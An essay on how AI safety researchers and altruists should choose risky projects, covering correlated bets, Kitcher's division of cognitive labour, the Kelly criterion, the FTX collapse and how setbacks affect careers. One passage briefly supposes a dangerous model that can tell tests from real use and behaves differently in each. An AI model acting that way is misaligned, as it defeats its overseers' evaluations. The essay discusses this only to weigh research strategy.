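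Investors' luck moves together partly because they spread their money. Two people with different shares can both lower their risk by swapping half of them, and if everyone does this, everyone ends up owning roughly the same mix. Christiano concluded that his small share didn't settle the question. He had to ask how quickly returns diminish for the cause as a whole. (He still thought altruists should take more investment risk than most people, because he guessed that those returns diminish slowly and that other altruists invest too cautiously.)

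A later critic of bold philanthropic investing imagined a billionaire who divides $1 billion equally among 1,000 managers. Suppose the right plan for the whole sum is 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and 999 managers follow it. The last manager should follow it too, rather than put her whole share into stocks because it is only a thousandth of the money.

The critic allowed one exception, for a manager who can bet on a slightly favourable coin flip that nobody else has access to. She should stake everything, because the result doesn't depend on how the other managers fare. A start-up's result is also partly independent, but start-ups tend to fall furthest in a bad market. The critic's example was 2022, when cryptocurrencies and technology shares slumped and Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed.

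One reader objected that the argument claimed too much, because share prices follow the economy only loosely and have even less to do with poor countries' growth or natural disasters. An altruist's causes would then depend on the stock market much less than an ordinary saver's retirement does, so she could reasonably take more risk than the saver. The critic replied that the essay opposed only the unusually high risk tolerance that effective altruists had been recommending. The two disagreed about how strong the correlation is, but neither thought that having a small share was enough by itself.

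### From markets to assumptions

A researcher looks more like the manager with the coin than like an ordinary investor, since the stock market has little influence on whether her idea works. But her idea may depend on the same assumption as her colleagues' ideas. If many safety methods assume that a model behaves the same in use as in tests, and a dangerous model can distinguish the two, those methods will fail together.

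Correlated failure undermines the earlier result that a thousand independent long shots would almost certainly produce more than a thousand safe projects. Suppose all the long shots depend on one assumption, which has an even chance of being true. Each has a 20% chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each researcher still has a 10% chance overall, and the average total is still 2,000 units. But the field now gets either about 4,000 units or nothing, and half the time it would have done better with safe projects.

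In this example, the correlation between any two researchers' results is only 0.11, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. Two colleagues comparing their results would hardly notice it. But across a thousand researchers, it makes the average result per person about as unpredictable as it would be with nine independent researchers.

### Success at the wrong time

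Someone who values every unit equally can ignore all this, because 2,000 units on average is 2,000 units. For anyone else, the effect on a single researcher's choice follows from a short derivation. Let S be the progress that everyone else makes, d the progress that she adds, and V the value of the total. As before, a small contribution adds about V′(S) × d, where V′(S) is the worth of one more unit when the others have produced S. Both S and d are uncertain, so she needs the average of this product. Writing E for an average, that is

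E[V′(S) × d] = E[V′(S)] × E[d] + Cov(V′(S), d)

The first term is the average worth of a unit multiplied by the average number of units she produces. If it were the only term, she could rank projects by expected units, as a risk-neutral person does. The last term, the covariance, measures whether she tends to succeed when a unit is worth more or less than usual. It is zero if her success is independent of everyone else's.

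If the value of total progress is concave, each additional unit of progress is worth less when other researchers have succeeded. The output of a project that succeeds only when theirs do therefore has a negative covariance with the value of a unit, and a researcher should mark the project down. If value is convex, each additional unit is worth more when others have succeeded, so she should mark the same project up.

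To see how large the correction can be, suppose 500 researchers do safe projects, which yield about 450 units in total. Another 500 take long shots that depend on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, these long shots add about 2,000 units. A newcomer can do a safe project or take a long shot that depends on the assumption, has nothing to do with it, or can succeed only if it is false. Each long shot has a 10% chance overall of producing 20 units.

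| Newcomer's project | Concave value: 1,000 × ln(S) | Linear value: S | Convex value: S²/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Long shot, same assumption | 0.8 | 2 | 9.8 |
| Long shot, unrelated | 2.6 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Long shot, opposite assumption | 4.4 | 2 | 1.8 |

(Scores are comparable down a column and not along a row.)

In the concave column, one more unit is worth 2.22 if the popular assumption is false and 0.41 if it is true, or 1.32 on average. An unrelated long shot produces 2 units on average, so it scores 2.6. For a long shot that shares the popular assumption, the covariance of −1.8 lowers the score to 0.8. The safe project scores 1.2, so it beats the popular long shot even though the newcomer is only one person among a thousand.

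The correction is large here because most of what the field achieves depends on whether the popular assumption is true. If the field already had 10,000 units of progress, another 2,000 would hardly change the value of the next one, and the popular long shot would again be worth about twice as much as the safe project. To judge how large the correction is, she therefore has to compare the progress the crowd might add with what the field already has, since she can learn very little from the size of her own contribution.

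### When one success is enough

Suppose 100 researchers work on a problem that needs solving only once, and each has a 2% chance of solving it. If their chances are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

Now suppose they all depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true, and each has a 20% chance of success if it is. Each person's chance is still 2%, but the group's chance can't exceed 10%. With 100 people trying, someone will almost certainly succeed if the assumption is true, so the group's chance is very close to 10%.

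The group can also split up among approaches with different assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of being true:

| Number of approaches | People on each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 19% |
| 5 | 20 | 41% |
| 10 | 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 5 | 75% |
| 100 | 1 | 87% |

The average number of successes is 2 in every row. When all the researchers take a single approach, either about 20 succeed or none do, and 19 of the 20 successes are redundant.

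The first person on an approach raises the group's chance of success by 2 percentage points. The tenth raises it by 0.27 points, since she makes a difference only if the assumption is true, the nine before her fail, and she succeeds (0.1 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2). If 100 researchers each worked on a different assumption, the hundredth would also add 0.27 points.

Once an approach is crowded, a much less plausible one can be a better choice. Suppose ten people already work on an approach whose assumption has a 10% chance of being true. An eleventh would add 0.21 points. Suppose she instead started on an approach whose assumption has a 2% chance of being true, with the same 20% chance of success if it is. She would then add 0.36 points.

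In the running example, suppose the long shot's 10% chance of success combines a 20% chance that the idea is right and a 50% chance that a given researcher can make it work if it is. If only the first success counts, the first person to try it adds 2 units on average, the second adds 1 and the third adds 0.5. A third researcher would have more impact with the safe project, worth 0.9 units, even though she is as likely to succeed at the long shot as the first researcher. If the attempts were independent, with no shared idea that could be wrong, the long shot would be the better choice for the first eight people.

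A researcher can reason this way without disliking risk. She is still maximising expected value, but she counts her marginal contribution rather than the chance that her own project works.

### Prize-seekers and the high-minded

A research community can do badly even if each member chooses the approach most likely to succeed. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. They agree that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so they all use it, and they never find the structure because only model-building would have worked.

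Kitcher gives each method a curve for its chance of success as more people join. In his simpler case, the chance with n people is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building, only one of the methods can work, and k is 0.05. If everyone uses crystallography, the community's chance is about 60%. The best split is 57 people on crystallography and 43 on model-building, which raises the chance to 83%. Crystallography is twice as promising, but after its first 14 recruits the next person does more good on the other method.

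Kitcher then imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists are ruthless egoists. Each wants the prize for solving the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Chemists using the less popular method would have fewer rivals for the prize, so some switch to it. With the numbers above, 72 chemists end up on one method and 28 on the other. The community's chance of solving the structure is then 81%, almost as high as under the best split.

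Careerists avoid crowded problems because they would have to share the credit, and as a result the field covers more possibilities. An altruist who doesn't care about credit lacks this reason to avoid crowds. If she asks only which approach is most promising, she will choose the same one as every other altruist who has read the same arguments. To do better than the careerists, she has to look at where other people are working and be willing to pursue an idea she considers less likely to succeed.

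*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) uses similar reasoning to explain why the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, however close the others were. Strevens treats this and other reward schemes as ways to distribute effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes that published findings replicate, meaning that other scientists get the same result when they repeat the work. He argues that rewarding only the first discoverer systematically discourages people from checking. His objection also applies to the example of the 100 researchers, where I counted only the first success. If that success might be a mistake, a second person on the same approach is worth more than the table implies.

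Effective altruists have worried about herding in their own careers. *The career and the community* argues that graduates in the movement drift towards a small set of high-status jobs. Each applicant takes the number of other applicants as evidence that the job is worth having, and advice loses its caveats as it spreads. The essay warns that people may leave a field such as politics just before an opportunity opens up there. It is about jobs rather than research topics, and it acknowledges that many of its claims are unsubstantiated. But the people it describes share values, read the same analyses and would rather be useful than original, much like Kitcher's first group of chemists.

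### What simulated scientists can and can't show

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is and how many people are using it. He calls this an idealisation and suggests that real scientists have a rougher sense of whether a method is over- or under-subscribed. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists who start without this knowledge and move around a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square was a possible approach to a topic, and its height was the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid had two hills, which the scientists couldn't see from a distance.

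"Controls" ignored everyone else. "Followers" preferred squares that others had explored, while "mavericks" avoided them. Followers did worse than controls. Four hundred followers explored 17% of the valuable squares before they got stuck, often circling on one another's trails, whereas 400 controls explored 24% in half the time allowed. Weisberg and Muldoon report that mavericks vastly outperformed both groups, and that adding mavericks to a population of followers made the followers more productive.

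This result, which would encourage anyone with an unpopular idea, hasn't held up well. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the code for two of the three strategies. On flat ground, for instance, the controls stood still 98% of the time. Ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, typically found both peaks in 141 steps, compared with 2,553 for the controls. Alexander and colleagues also tested more rugged landscapes and concluded that learning from others helps only in particular circumstances, which scientists may have no way of recognising.

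Weisberg and Muldoon's model suggests that every scientist should be a maverick who explores approaches others haven't tried. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blames this result on implausible modelling choices. Her own model shows a benefit from having some scientists explore and others follow, with one restriction. Weisberg and Muldoon themselves warned against drawing quantitative conclusions from their model. In it, research costs nothing, and an approach is worth as much to the tenth scientist who tries it as to the first, so the model leaves out the main reason to avoid a crowd.

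I would put more weight on Kitcher's simple calculations than on the simulations, which were meant to show how many mavericks a field needs but don't. His conclusion that the tenth person on an approach adds less than the first follows from two assumptions, that one success is enough and that the approach might be wrong.

### Reasons to join the crowd

Both of those assumptions can fail. Research is hard to do alone, and an approach may need a critical mass of people before it produces much. Kitcher's second curve models this. Suppose an approach reaches its full potential with 40 people. On this curve, one person achieves about 0.2% of that potential, ten achieve 16% and twenty achieve half, so the second ten add about twice as much as the first.

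The best division of labour then depends on how many people each approach needs. If the community is large enough to develop both approaches fully, it should split. If the whole community is barely enough for one approach, or too small even for that, everyone should work on the more promising one. For example, if two approaches are each useless with fewer than 60 researchers, splitting 100 researchers evenly between them guarantees failure. This is why the interpretability researcher who rejected the portfolio analogy thought that AI safety might have to concentrate on one kind of AI.

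When an approach needs a critical mass, a researcher who leaves a crowded field to start it does little good if nobody follows, so Kitcher's prize-seekers can get stuck on a single method. He points out that a laboratory director who brings a whole group along can start an approach that no individual could. In alignment, someone choosing a project for a team of ten has more reason to avoid the crowd than any member would alone.

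The same interpretability researcher gave a more personal reason, which was that they were much more productive at interpretability than at anything else they had tried. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can outweigh a good deal of crowding. In the earlier example, the eleventh person would add 0.21 points on the popular approach and 0.36 on the less plausible one. If she were twice as good at the popular approach, with a 40% chance of success when its assumption was true, she would add 0.43 points there and should stay. But if the alternative were untried and just as plausible, she would have to be more than eight times as good at the popular approach to justify staying.

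### How many separate bets is alignment research making?

Whether researchers are taking the same long shot depends on what their work assumes, so the total number of researchers doesn't show how many share one. An interpretability researcher and someone who builds safety tests may rely on the same belief about future AI, while two interpretability researchers may rely on different ones. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) sorted the field by its assumptions, starting with how closely future AI would resemble present systems. Safety researchers in industry tended to expect more resemblance than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She thought the institute's controversial work was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that nobody else was exploring.

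Krakovna also listed assumptions she thought too few people were working on. One was that advanced AI might be modular, built from separately trained parts that could check one another. To keep the field varied, she suggested that funders might filter out weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. She judged a line of research by whether it helped cover the space of reasonable assumptions. The assumptions need to be reasonable because the first person on an approach adds 2 points only if the approach has a real chance of being right.

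The field had made one correlated bet by then. The 2022 portfolio proposal criticized AI safety for spending a very large fraction of its resources on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A few early safety researchers had thought it the most likely route to general AI. The rest of machine learning was making much of its progress with other forms of deep learning, which few safety researchers were working on. Reinforcement learning later became an important stage in training language models, so the work wasn't wasted, but it had left the field with too few people in other areas.

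The most widely shared assumption today seems to be that dangerous AI will resemble current neural networks closely enough for lessons to carry over. Anthropic's automated researchers, Google DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability and even ARC's mathematics all depend on it to some degree, while agent foundations depends on it much less. The assumption is more plausible than it was in 2017, because AI companies now build their most capable systems from neural networks. Sharing an assumption that is 90% likely to be true does limited damage, because there is only a 10% chance that it is false and the projects relying on it fail together. It is also hard to do useful work on the remaining 10%, because nobody can describe the kind of AI it would involve.

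I worry more about shared measurements. Training methods, monitoring and proxy tasks can look like separate bets while researchers judge all of them by whether models pass similar tests. Such tests can fall short, as Anthropic's pre-release audits already have. If they can't detect the failures that matter most, the methods researchers chose for doing well on them could fail together, however different those methods are.

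The evidence from funding is harder to interpret. The recent grants for mathematical approaches to safety would support, for a year, a group more than a fifth as large as the technical staff in the 2025 count, though some recipients may be academics whom the count left out. So at least one large bet is going to work outside the field's mainstream. But this also means a single funder can redirect a noticeable share of the field, and if its judgement is mistaken, many projects will be wrong for the same reason.

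Automated research could make the field much larger without making it much more varied. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested relied heavily on published techniques. A thousand copies of one model can test far more variations than a thousand people, but they have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. A human researcher choosing a long shot in such a field should ask whether the agents would have tried it anyway, and whether it could still work if the assumption behind most of their attempts is false.

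## Does a series of bets call for more caution than a single one?

Nearly all the calculations so far cover a single choice of project, but a researcher chooses many times in a career. A gamble worth taking once could be a bad one to repeat if each failure leaves her with less to gamble. Gamblers and investors have studied this problem, and many stake only part of their money on each bet, however good the odds. Sam Bankman-Fried argued publicly that altruists should stake more. In early 2022 he was the biggest single source of money for effective altruist projects, according to 80,000 Hours, and his views on risk drew much more attention after FTX collapsed that November.

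### Staking everything and staking a fifth

Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and can bet at even odds on a coin that she knows will land her way 60% of the time. If she stakes all her money, she has a 60% chance of $200 and a 40% chance of nothing, which averages $120. Each further bet of all her money multiplies the average by 1.2, so after ten bets it is $619. But she has money left only if she wins all ten, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Of every thousand gamblers who play this way, about six finish with $102,400 each and the rest have nothing. Those who lost everything have reached *ruin*, a loss after which no further bets are possible.

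The *Kelly criterion* is a rule for choosing stakes so that money grows as fast as possible over many bets. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) derives it for a gambler whose private wire brings him baseball results while he can still bet at the original odds. The wire is sometimes wrong, so staking everything on each message would maximize his average winnings but probably leave him broke. Under the Kelly criterion, he instead stakes the same fraction of his money each time.

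If that fraction is f, a win multiplies his money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, he has his starting sum multiplied by

(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Over a long series of bets, the share he wins settles close to p, the chance of winning each one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so his average growth per bet approaches

g = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

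Growth is fastest where the slope of g is zero, which happens when p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = 2p − 1

With a 60% chance of winning, he should stake 20% of his money. With a 51% chance he should stake 2%, and with an even chance or worse he shouldn't bet. The table gives the results of ten bets at 60%, starting from $100.

| Share of money staked each time | Average result | Median result |
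|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $116 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $148 | $122 |
| 40% | $216 | $98 |
| 100% | $619 | $0 |

(The median is the middle result, which comes from six wins and four losses.)

The average outcome keeps rising with the stake, but the median outcome peaks at a stake of 20%. A gambler who stakes 40% each time loses a little in a typical run, even though every bet is in her favour.

The formula also requires knowing the true odds. If she believes she wins 60% of the time but really wins 55%, her 20% stake is twice what it should be, and her money doesn't grow in the long run. *Never Go Full Kelly* recommends staking less than the formula gives, partly for this reason and partly because the swings are hard to bear. According to the LessWrong post *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, someone who follows the formula exactly for 100 bets, with a true 60% chance of winning each,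 has a 9.3% chance of ending up with half her money or less. Staking 8% instead of 20% lowers that chance to about 0.6%.

### Is the rule only for people with diminishing returns?

Kelly's gambler maximises the average logarithm of his money, and a logarithmic curve also made the careerist prefer the safe project. So the rule might suit only people who benefit less from each extra dollar than from the one before. If so, an altruist for whom every dollar does the same good could ignore it.

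In the LessWrong post *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM argues that Kelly's rule comes from repetition. A share that is equally likely to rise 50% or fall 40% each day gains 5% a day on average, but a rise followed by a fall turns $100 into $90. An investor who keeps all her money in it will almost certainly lose it over time. If she keeps only a tenth of her money in it, rebalancing each day, the same two days leave her with $100.80. These results don't depend on how much she values money. SimonM adds that Kelly's rule reaches a target sum fastest, and that no other strategy has more than an even chance of beating it.

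In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, Abram Demski (2021) replied that repetition makes no difference to someone who wants the highest average return. The average return on two independent bets is the product of their average returns, so she does best by maximising each one, which means staking everything both times. Demski agrees that this looks crazy, but he argues that if she dislikes the result, she didn't want to maximise average money even on a single bet.

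Demski also objects to judging a strategy by its typical result. In his example, a fair coin pays three times the stake on heads, and a player who starts with $100 stakes half her money on each of 100 flips. Heads doubles her money and tails halves it, so with exactly 50 heads she ends with $100. With 51 heads she has $400 and with 49 she has $25, and those two outcomes are nearly as likely as 50. They average $212.50, well above the typical $100. Demski accepts one argument that doesn't depend on diminishing returns: someone might want to end up richer than other people. He still thinks Kelly's rule is a decent rule of thumb, because people seem to value money roughly logarithmically.

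Kelly's paper supports both sides. He wrote that the reason for the rule has "nothing to do with" how much the gambler values money. But he conceded that if the betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the right stake depends on what being broke and having a fortune are worth to the gambler. The economist Paul Samuelson pressed that objection for years, including in his 1979 paper *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*. He accepted that over many rounds Kelly's gambler would almost certainly end up richer than him, but he didn't think this was a reason to give up his own tastes for risk.

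Demski and Samuelson have the better argument. The mathematics shows how to be almost sure of finishing ahead, but not whether an altruist should want that. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* gives an example where an altruist shouldn't. A deadly parasite has infected all 1,024 residents of a town, and one gold coin pays to cure one of them, chosen at random. A visitor with a single coin can bet it double or nothing up to ten times, with a 51% chance of winning each time. If she buys a cure at once, each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of living. If she bets everything ten times, each has about a 1 in 840 chance, which is her chance of winning every bet (0.51¹⁰) and being able to cure the whole town. Betting is therefore better for each resident, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

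### The altruist who wanted to bet more

Sarah Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes a 2020 Twitter thread in which Bankman-Fried argued against Kelly's rule. He imagined having $100,000 and one chance at a bet that pays 10,000 times the stake but wins only 10% of the time. Kelly's rule recommends staking about $10,000. He said he would stake more like $50,000, because he planned to give his money away and thought the good it did would grow almost in proportion to the amount. He would keep the other half because someone who loses everything can never bet again.

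In April 2022 he told 80,000 Hours that there was probably at least $100 billion worth of good things to do with money, so an altruist should try to "hit home runs". On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said he expected people who try to help the world to be over-represented among the most successful and "maybe least successful".

The economist Tyler Cowen pushed the idea further in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a 2022 episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

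Bankman-Fried first wanted to be sure that people wouldn't have colonised the new Earth anyway, then accepted the hypothetical. Cowen took this to mean that he would keep playing, and asked whether that wouldn't "St. Petersburg paradox" everyone into nonexistence. (The St. Petersburg game is a coin-tossing lottery whose average prize is infinite, although nearly every player wins little.) Bankman-Fried replied that the result might instead be "an enormously valuable existence". He didn't explicitly say that he would play, but he didn't dispute Cowen's inference. Ten rounds would give a 1 in 840 chance of 1,024 Earths and otherwise nothing, an average of 1.22 Earths. Someone following Kelly's rule would refuse to play, because players can't stake less than the whole planet.

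Constantin thinks Bankman-Fried was wrong even by his own standards because, as Tomasik also argued, returns diminish when someone gives away very large sums. She is less convincing when she says that staking more than Kelly makes sense only for someone willing to go broke almost surely, because money can still grow in the long run at stakes well above Kelly. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 20% of one's money, but money grows in the long run at any stake below about 39%.

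Constantin is right, though, that his example of bold risk-taking wasn't especially bold. Before founding FTX, he gave it a 20% chance of success, and he thought success could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Most people would take that bet whatever they thought about risk. She wants readers to distinguish ordinary long shots like this from repeatedly staking everything, which almost guarantees ruin.

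### The collapse, and how much the theory explains

FTX collapsed within a few days in November 2022. The company filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried resigned (Pushkin, *Sam Bankman-Fried Revisited*, 2022). He later received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, 2024).

The fraud is a separate issue from risk neutrality, which is a view about which gambles are better and gives no one the right to gamble with other people's deposits. Wiblin, writing soon afterwards, said that if the news reports were accurate, this was "not just a coin flip that came up tails", because FTX had misappropriated money to make risky investments. Customers' losses are outcomes worse than zero even in a narrow expected-value calculation. Bankman-Fried's public examples left such outcomes out, because the worst that could happen to a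 bettor in them was ending up with nothing.

Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk may still have contributed to the crash. Constantin points out that FTX borrowed money against its own token, an arrangement that could fail as soon as the token's price fell. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, had endorsed double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage on her blog. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* gives about an 80% chance that the crash wouldn't have happened without these attitudes, but also names the fraudulent loans to Alameda as a necessary cause. One commenter thought the real cause was arrogance and negligence, and that the philosophy might have been a smokescreen. Another warned against trusting the stated principles of anyone who commits fraud on that scale. The borrowing is consistent with what Bankman-Fried and Ellison said about risk, but many people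 have committed fraud without a theory of risk.

80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of ambitiously pursuing a high-impact career. On 17 November it added a notice to the interview page saying that it no longer endorsed this. Wiblin had described Bankman-Fried's approach as "totally rational", and now called that "somewhere between an oversimplification and an error". Given a choice between $1 billion for certain and a 10% chance of $15 billion to give away, Wiblin would lean towards the certain billion. If the sums were $1 million and $15 million, he would gamble. One reader thought that donors should probably take the gamble even with billions, because each extra dollar could do about as much good as the last dollars spent now.

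Wiblin also described a kind of ruin that Kelly's formula leaves out. People build careers and organisations around the money they expect from a foundation. A donor who gambles the whole endowment and loses can leave these people with half-finished work, which may be worse than if the foundation had never started. The leader of a research group is in a similar position, because if a bet fails and the group closes, its members lose their jobs too.

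### What does a failed project use up?

A researcher's results mostly add up from one project to the next, whereas each bet multiplies the gambler's $100. If a project yields 20 units, the field has 20 more units, but her next project doesn't become 20 times as large. She also spends each year whether or not the project succeeds, and she can't save up the years in which she took no risk and stake them all at once later.

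Kelly covered this case at the end of his paper. If the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should ignore logarithms and put the dollar on whichever bet has the highest average return. A commenter on *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* says that Kelly's rule isn't optimal for many high-frequency traders either, because they exploit opportunities of limited size and couldn't bet twice as much if they had twice as much money.

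A researcher with a secure salary is close to the man who can bet one dollar a week, so by Kelly's reasoning she should take the long shot every time. Because each bet is small, she also keeps her earlier successes when a later project fails, whereas a gambler who stakes everything each time loses it all with one loss. If she takes eight long shots, each with a 10% chance of success, she has a 57% chance of at least one success.

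Some gains and losses do carry over from one project to the next. A successful researcher may attract money and colleagues, so part of her return compounds. A failed project can use up her savings, her credibility with funders, and her chance of another attempt. It can also damage the wider field's credibility. Kelly's reasoning applies to any loss that leaves less to stake on the next project.

Savings are the closest match to the gambler's money, since a researcher who supports herself while she tries an idea has to stop when the money runs out. But people often misjudge how much they have to lose, according to *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a LessWrong post from March 2026. Kelly's rule treats having no money as infinitely bad, but a newly qualified doctor with a small student debt is hardly destitute, because she has decades of earnings ahead. Under the rule, someone with a 75% chance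 of winning should stake half of what she has. If her future earnings are worth 20% of her current savings, she should stake 60% of those savings, and if they are worth as much as her savings, she should stake all of them.

One commenter objected that the author would be less cavalier if he were betting his future earnings too. This is a serious objection for a researcher, because she may be betting hers. She can reasonably be bold if a failed year costs her only some savings, but she has much more at stake if it also means that nobody will hire her.

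### Eight projects in a row

An altruist who values every unit of progress equally can take this into account without a logarithm by adding up the expected progress over her whole career, allowing for the chance that it ends early. Suppose she has time for eight projects. If failure never ends her career, eight long shots yield 8 × 2 = 16 units on average and eight safe projects yield 8 × 0.9 = 7.2.

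Now suppose each failure carries a 30% chance that she leaves research for good. The long shot fails 90% of the time, so each one has a 27% chance of ending her career and a 73% chance of leaving her able to continue. The safe project ends her career only 3% of the time. If v is the average yield of one project and s is the chance of continuing after it, her expected total is

v × (1 + s + s² + … + s⁷) = v × (1 − s⁸) / (1 − s)

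For long shots this gives 2 × 3.4 = 6.8 units, and for safe projects 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.5. She completes fewer than half as many long shots as safe projects, so long shots lose nearly all of their advantage.

| Chance that a failure ends her career | Eight safe projects | Eight long shots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2 | 16.0 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 5.1 | 2.2 |

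The two policies tie when the chance that a failure ends her career is about 32%. Below that, a risk-neutral altruist should prefer a career of long shots, and above it she should prefer a career of safe projects. She isn't being risk-averse in either case. The real chance is an empirical question, and it probably differs between a tenured professor and someone on a one-year grant.

The table treats her departure as a complete loss, which is right for the careerist but often wrong for the altruist, because her employer or funder may hire a replacement. If the replacement would produce half of what she would have produced in the remaining years, then at a 30% chance of leaving, the long shots are worth about 10.2 units to the field and the safe projects 6.8. An altruist who is easy to replace therefore has less reason to protect her career than one with rare skills, although losing it would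 hurt both equally.

She also doesn't have to choose the same kind of project every time. With a 30% chance of leaving after a failure, choosing the long shot over the safe project gains 1.1 units now but adds 24 percentage points to the chance of losing the rest of her career. So the long shot is better only when the rest of her career is worth less than about 4.6 units (1.1 / 0.24). The best plan is four safe projects followed by four long shots, which yields 8.1 units on average, more than choosing only safe projects or only long shots.

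This reverses the usual advice to take risks while young, because a young researcher has the most future projects to lose. But the calculation leaves out that some people can easily find another job early on, and that some would learn from an early attempt whether they are good at ambitious work. The usual advice may still be right for them.

The number of projects she has time for also matters. If she expects powerful AI to make her work obsolete before she can finish more than four, she should take long shots from the start. *Local memes against geometric rationality* similarly argues that a gambler with only a few rounds left can hardly justify a strategy designed for the long run.

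The closest thing to Kelly's partial stake is to divide each period between the two kinds of work. Suppose that half her time produces half the result with the same chance of success, so each period she has a 90% chance of 0.5 units and a 10% chance of 10 units. She then averages 1.45 units per period and produces nothing in only 9% of periods. If her funder has a 30% chance of dropping her after each period with no results, she can expect about 10.6 units over eight periods, against 6.8 from long shots alone. But an ambitious idea may need all of someone's attention. If working on it half-time cut its chance of success from 10% to 3%, she could expect only about 5.4 units over the eight periods.

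## Does repeated failure wear researchers down enough to matter?

In the eight-project example, each failure had some chance of ending the researcher's career, for unspecified reasons. Her funder may drop her, but she may also lose heart and quit, or stay and do worse work. An altruist has to count that lost work too, so a cautious choice now could do more good over her whole career than a bold one.

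Exhaustion is a reason to choose a safer project only if failure itself causes it. If AI safety work is exhausting whichever project a researcher picks, she may need shorter hours or a better employer, but that exhaustion gives her no reason to prefer the safe project.

Suppose each failure gives her a chance q of leaving research and, if she stays, lowers her output on every later project by a share w. On average, a failure then costs her this share of her remaining output:

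δ = 1 − (1 − q) × (1 − w)

On average, a 30% chance of quitting lowers her output as much as a permanent 30% drop in productivity. The earlier break-even point therefore still applies, and eight safe projects beat eight long shots only if δ is above about 32%. If failure makes her better at research, w is negative and can offset some or all of q.

Researchers also leave after successes, so q should include only the extra departures that failure causes. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* (Haggerty and Fenton, 2018) followed 1,496 scientists who won their first major grant from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% had failed to win another. If our researcher had a 10% chance of leaving after every project, whatever its result, she would have fewer future projects to lose, and the break-even value of δ would rise to about 41%.

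### Just missing a grant

The best estimate of q comes from *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019). Wang and colleagues studied junior scientists who applied for the NIH's standard research grant between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first application. The NIH funds proposals largely by whether their scores clear a cut-off, so they compared 623 people who just missed it with 561 who just cleared it. The two groups hadn't differed significantly beforehand on any of 11 measures, including publications and citations. The winners' grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

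A near miss added about 12.6 percentage points to the chance that an applicant would disappear permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years. The near-miss applicants who stayed published about as many papers as the winners who stayed, but more of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners. The gap was similar in the next five years.

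One explanation is selection. If failure drives out less determined or less able researchers, the survivors will look better even if failure taught them nothing. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, until both groups had lost the same share of people. This raised the winners' average as far as it plausibly could, but the near-miss group still did better. They concluded that selection may explain part of the gap but not all of it, although in one version of the test the gap in highly cited papers per person was no longer statistically significant. They also tested whether the near-miss group had found better collaborators, moved institution or changed topic, but none of these accounted for the difference.

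This dispute matters little to an altruist, who cares about the total output of everyone who started. Whether the people who left would have written few important papers or the people who stayed improved, the loss is smaller than 12.6% suggests. If 12.6% fewer people each produce 21% more highly cited papers, the group's total is about 6% higher (0.874 × 1.21 = 1.06). Some winners left too, so the proportional loss is slightly larger than 12.6%. The totals are therefore probably about level, which puts δ close to zero on this measure.

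Even if researchers who stayed did not improve, eight long shots would still be ahead at a δ of 12.6%, by 10.9 units to 6.9. For δ to reach the 32% break-even point, each failure would also have to permanently reduce the productivity of those who stay by about 22%.

Missing a grant differs from failing at a project, however. A nearly fundable score is somewhat encouraging, whereas a failed long shot may leave a researcher with a wasted year and an idea that turned out to be wrong. But the near-miss applicants also lost $1.3 million in expected funding, so some probably left for lack of money rather than morale. Wang and colleagues say they can't tell how far their findings extend beyond near misses.

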